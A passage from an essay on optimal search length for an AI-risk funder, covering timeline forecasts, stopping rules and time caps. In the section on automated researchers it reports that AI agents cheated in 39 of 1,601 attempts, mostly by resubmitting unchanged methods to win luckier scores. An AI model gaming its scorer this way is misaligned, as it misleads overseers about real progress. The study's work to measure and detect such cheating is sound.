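| Expert panel: 2050 | 24 | 8 years | 6 years |

The gap between forecasts matters far more here than the difference between the two tails. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts define their milestones differently. The expert panel requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. None of these milestones exactly matches the funder's deadline, the date after which her grants can no longer help.

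The forecasters also disagree about the evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the shortest forecasts rely on benchmarks. He calculates that on real work inside AI companies, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, whereas the benchmark trend implies many hours. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had expected slower progress, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. According to the METR note, one uncertain parameter in a more complex model can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. At α = 2, that would lengthen the funder's search from eight months to almost eight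 years.

Forecasts can also change faster than a search progresses. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. A funder who began searching then, with α = 2, would have planned to search for 20 to 40 months. By October 2026 Hassabis's new dates implied a total search of only 12 to 16 months, and she had already spent ten months searching. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

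### Planning for more than one deadline

Ord argues against choosing any single date. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he thinks that waiting for the uncertainty to resolve would leave only blunt, last-minute responses.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 3 or 20 years away, α = 2, and the funder spends nothing until the search ends. The expected good is highest if she searches for 6.7 years, the same as if she knew that she had 20. If the deadline comes after 3 years, she will have achieved nothing. The longer search still has the higher expected good because a good intervention has so many more years to work if the deadline is late.

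That assumes a year of work is worth the same whichever deadline is real. Suppose instead that an intervention's value depends on the share of the available time it runs, so that running for two years out of three does about as much good as running for thirteen out of twenty. The best search then lasts 1.7 years, although a search of 6.7 years is only about 2% worse. A three-year search is considerably worse than either, because it leaves no time to run the intervention if the early deadline is real and ends too soon to make full use of the late one.

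The right length therefore depends on how much more a year of work achieves when little time is left. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* thinks it achieves a lot more, because fewer people are doing the work, the world has changed less since they planned it, and the danger is greater. The commenter puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. These figures roughly match a constant risk with an expected wait of about seven years. At α = 2, the formula for a random deadline then gives a search of 3.6 years, or about 1.8 years if only the share of available time counts.

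### Acting on the current best option

The funder can avoid much of this dilemma by paying for the best option she has found while she keeps looking. The search then costs only the labour and money it diverts. Let d be the share of her resources that the search uses. If she can switch to a better option at no cost, one more year of search improves everything she does afterwards, and its price is a fraction d of that year's work. The gain and the price are equal when

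(T − t) / (αt) = d

which gives

t = T / (1 + αd)

When d is 1, nothing useful happens during the search, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the search takes a tenth of her resources and α is 2, she should search for two and a half of the three years. This does 58% more good than searching for one year and then acting for two. With a random deadline, the best search length becomes M/(αd), which is 50 years if the expected wait is ten years, so in practice she should never stop searching.

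Few commitments are this easy to reverse. A research programme has to hire people, and those people may have left other jobs. Suppose a new intervention needs k years to set up and L years remain. It can then use only a share 1 − k/L of the remaining time, so it must be better than the current one by a factor of L/(L − k) before a switch is worthwhile. With a Pareto tail, this multiplies the expected gain from another candidate by

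(1 − k/L)^α

At α = 2, with a year of set-up and three years left, the gain from searching falls to 44% of what it would be if switching took no time, but with ten years left it falls only to 81%. The funder should therefore wait longer before making her first commitment when little time is left and switching takes a long time, or start with grants she can end easily.

Some of the best options may also be slow. Ord lists founding an organisation, building up a research field and training students among the projects that can have large benefits after several years. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that there is a one-in-five chance transformative AI will come sooner, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in 2027 would think a book has almost no value.

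### When options age or run out

The formulas also assume that a candidate found in the first month keeps its full value until the search ends. Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years ago, and he expects technology, politics and the leading companies to change as much again by 2035. An intervention designed for today's AI companies might be worth much less by then.

Suppose every unfunded candidate loses value at a rate δ per year. A candidate found u years ago is now worth more than x only if it was originally worth more than x × e^(δu). Under a Pareto tail, it is e^(−αδu) times as likely as a new candidate to exceed x. If candidates lose half their value each year and α is 2, a year-old candidate is a quarter as likely as a new one to exceed x. However long the funder searches, her list is never worth more than about nine months of new candidates.

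This cuts the best search length from 12 months to about 8 with a three-year deadline, and from 40 months to about 17 with a ten-year deadline. These figures assume that an intervention stops losing value once the funder pays for it, perhaps because its staff adapt to new developments. If it keeps losing value, the funder has a reason to search again later, even if she was right to stop the first time.

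Good options may also become harder to find. If the funder has to search four times as long to double her list, the number of candidates grows with the square root of time, and the best search length is T/(2α + 1). With a three-year deadline, that is about seven months at α = 2 and five at α = 3.

### Cheaper candidates from AI tools

AI tools could change these numbers by producing candidates much faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten faults in language models, including deception and flattering the user. For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small model, ran the training for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate program and tried again.

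An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours produced about 150 scored methods for at most $960, not counting the computers used for training. One idea from a human who took the full eight hours cost $1,200. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the humans closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the 28 human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results.

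The best of 150 noisy scores is also subject to the optimizer's curse, and the researchers say this biases the agents' figure upwards. As a check, they hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores could no longer serve as a fair test of the chosen one. For the final test they used Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, because they had not used its results to make the choice.

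Some agents tried to exploit the optimizer's curse. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these repeats reached the top three for its fault.

The search worked because the researchers could easily measure each result. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, and that some faults may appear only in tasks lasting several days, where every trial would be slow. A policy campaign is even harder to test. Inc. Russia describes a similar bottleneck in science, where researchers have to check and interpret a growing number of results produced with AI.

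For many funders, finding ideas has never been the most time-consuming part of the search. *Our Research Process 2019/2020* gives a time budget for Charity Entrepreneurship, which looks for promising new charities to start. In each cause area, the organisation planned 25 hours to generate about 300 ideas, 100 hours to sort them, 60 hours for short reports on 30 of them and 800 hours for detailed reports on ten. Fully automating idea generation would have saved less than 3% of the planned hours.

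A tool that assesses ideas could save much more, but it may also make larger errors. Suppose errors multiply an option's true value, α is 2, and a tool makes assessments ten times cheaper but raises the typical error from a factor of 2.7 to 7.4 (σ = 1 to σ = 2). The funder can then assess ten times as many options, and the best of them is worth about 3.2 times as much. But because of the larger errors, the share of the best option's value that she gets by choosing the highest estimate falls to 22% of what it was before. Overall, she ends up with 29% less. At α = 3, she ends up with 89% less.

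She could instead assess 2.5 times as many options, using four cheap assessments for each. If the four assessments have independent errors, averaging them brings σ back to 1, and at α = 2 she ends up with 58% more than before. Four answers from one AI model probably share many mistakes, though, so she would need different models, different evidence or human reviewers to get most of this gain.

### A rule for the next assessment

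The funder doesn't need to fix the length of her search at the start. Before each assessment, she can ask whether it is worth its cost. She should continue while

expected rise in corrected value × money still to be directed > good lost through the assessment

The good lost is what her leading option would have done with the money spent on the assessment, plus what it would have done during any delay. She can make the comparison in dollars by dividing both sides by that option's corrected value.

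Suppose she has $10 million and estimates that her leading option is worth 100 times the median, with errors of σ = 1 in the logarithm. She is unsure whether values follow the lognormal distribution or the Pareto tail compared earlier, which have the same cutoffs for the top 10% and the top 1%.

| | Lognormal (τ = 1.5) | Pareto tail (α = 1.47) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected value of the leader | 34 | 38 |
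| Chance that the next candidate beats it | 0.53% | 0.57% |
| Average margin if it does | 21 | 81 |
| Expected rise in corrected value | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| As a share of the leader's value | 0.33% | 1.2% |
| Worth, with $10 million to direct | $33,000 | $120,000 |

Each assessment costs her $10,000 and delays the grant by a week. If the deadline is random, with an expected wait of five years, a week's delay loses 1/260 of the good the grant would do, a loss worth about $38,000. The total cost per assessment is $48,000, so she should stop if values are lognormal and continue if they have the Pareto tail. The estimate above which she would accept an option is about 80 under the lognormal and about 190 under the Pareto tail.

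If she funds her leader when the tail is really Pareto, she gives up nearly half of the good she could expect from the longer search. If she holds out for 190 when values are really lognormal, she gives up about a third of the good she could expect from stopping. Of these two policies, the longer search is better if she thinks the tail is more than about 26% likely to be Pareto. But even with a Pareto tail, she has only a 37% chance of finding an option that reaches 190 before the deadline, and if she doesn't find one, the $10 million does nothing. A funder who finds that risk unacceptable should stop, or start paying for the leader while she searches.

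The expected wait can determine whether she should keep searching, however heavy the tail is. If the wait is one year, a week's delay costs about $190,000, and she should stop searching under both distributions. If it is 24 years, a week's delay costs $8,000, and she should keep searching under both.

Paying in instalments also changes how long she should search. Suppose she starts funding the leading option now and can redirect any money she hasn't yet paid out. Then searching doesn't delay the funding, and each assessment costs only $10,000. If the same option stays in the lead, she should keep searching until the unspent balance falls to about $3 million under the lognormal or $800,000 under the Pareto tail.

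### Deciding how long to decide

To apply the rule, the funder has to estimate the tail, the size of her errors and the deadline, which takes time she could spend searching or acting. She might then ask how long to spend on those estimates, how long to spend answering that question, and so on, in principle forever.

A funder soon gains little by refining her estimate of the best search length. With a fixed deadline and α = 2, she loses 12% of the good she could have done if she searches for half the best length, and 29% if she searches for twice the best length. If she has three years and spends the first three months working out how long to search, she also loses 12%, even if her answer is perfect. A rough guess made in an afternoon is better than that if it falls between about half and 1.6 times the best length. She loses more by searching too long than by searching too briefly by the same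 factor, so if she is unsure of the best length, she should choose the shorter search.

A fixed time limit ends the regress without any calculation. Charity Entrepreneurship's *The Importance of Time Capping* (2018) recommends deciding in advance how many hours to spend on a research project or decision, because research has no natural end and people drift towards whatever they find interesting. The organisation spent one to five hours on each of 15 reports about animals. It could have spent twice as long on each of seven, but it only needed to decide roughly which animals to prioritise. A commenter on the forum version adds that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, has admitted to spending too much on evaluating the same interventions.

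Charity Entrepreneurship accepts that five years of research on animal charities would almost certainly produce better recommendations than one. But charities founded after the first year would have four more years to work, and the researchers could use that time to study other causes and recommend perhaps eight more charities. The deadline model shows when the charities' extra four years outweigh the better recommendations. At α = 2, the best option found in five years is worth about 2.2 times the best found in one. If no intervention starts until the research ends, one year of research is still better when the deadline is less than about eight years away. At α = 3, the threshold is about eleven years.

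The essay also claims that the first 10% of effort often captures 90% of a task's value. That may be true of polishing a report, but not of a search for outliers. The best option found in the first tenth of a long search is worth about 32% of the best found by the end at α = 2, and 46% at α = 3.

A single time limit for the whole search can also leave too little time for checking. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* therefore caps each stage separately. Researchers spend about 50 hours listing 150 to 400 ideas, 120 hours narrowing them to about 50, 130 hours narrowing them to 15, and 150 hours ranking the top ten. They then have 700 to 900 hours to study the finalists and choose two to four.

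A cap's main weakness is that it doesn't depend on what the search has found. An AI-risk funder could treat it as a maximum and apply the stopping rule within it. She would then stop early if she found something exceptional, and she wouldn't search past the cap because of a few promising late estimates.

### More prioritisation research, or action sooner?

The best-known case for prioritising first is Toby Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour to reduce existential risk. He argues that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may later learn that another risk mattered more, another approach was better, or mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

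Work that improves the overall direction, which Ord calls course setting, is worth more the earlier it happens, because it redirects everything that follows. Work that builds skills or brings in more people is also worth more early on. Ord thinks both kinds could plausibly be worth ten times as much now as later. Research with many stages that each depend on the one before may also need an early start, even if it is specific.

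*What if you're working on the wrong cause* makes a related argument for exploring, comparing learning about a cause to trying one of several slot machines. Someone who already knows a lot about neglected tropical diseases but little about trade reform would gain more from a day spent studying trade reform. The essay adds that the right amount of exploration depends on how much time is left.

The biggest change since Ord wrote in 2014 is how much time is left. He relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and recommended more course setting over the next decade and more direct work in the decades after. That decade ended in 2024. His current median is 2038, so about half the time from 2014 to that date has passed, and the same reasoning now supports direct work more strongly than it did then.

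In 2014, a commenter on Ord's essay thought that he undervalued direct work. The commenter argued that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, rather than people who just like to talk about it. Direct work also teaches lessons that theory can't, which help in deciding what to do next, and a movement that saves its efforts for later may fall apart before it uses them. These are reasons to act on the current best option during the search. Ord had allowed for some early research on similar grounds.

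Anyone who accepts the shortest forecasts has a stronger case for acting sooner. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced systems. On that view, a year spent comparing interventions could use up all the time left before such AI arrives.

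In Forethought's essay, Ord replies that people working on AI risk may already be betting on AI arriving early instead of merely insuring against it. As an example of what slow projects can achieve when there is time, he cites Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 and which more than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he grants that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still wants a balanced portfolio of approaches. The commenter who stressed the leverage of short timelines answers that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AI arrives early. If that is right, a funder who acts soon loses less by being wrong about the date than one who waits.

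Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that the field does too little to delay advanced AI compared with its work on making AI safe. In the deadline model, delay is valuable partly because it gives every other intervention more time. The good that a funder can do by searching and then acting grows as T^(1 + 1/α), so moving a three-year deadline back by one year would increase that good by 54% at α = 2. Most of the benefit of delay would go to other funders and researchers, who would also have an extra year. The funder should therefore assess proposals for delay early in her search, and consider both the time they could give everyone else and the chance that they fail.
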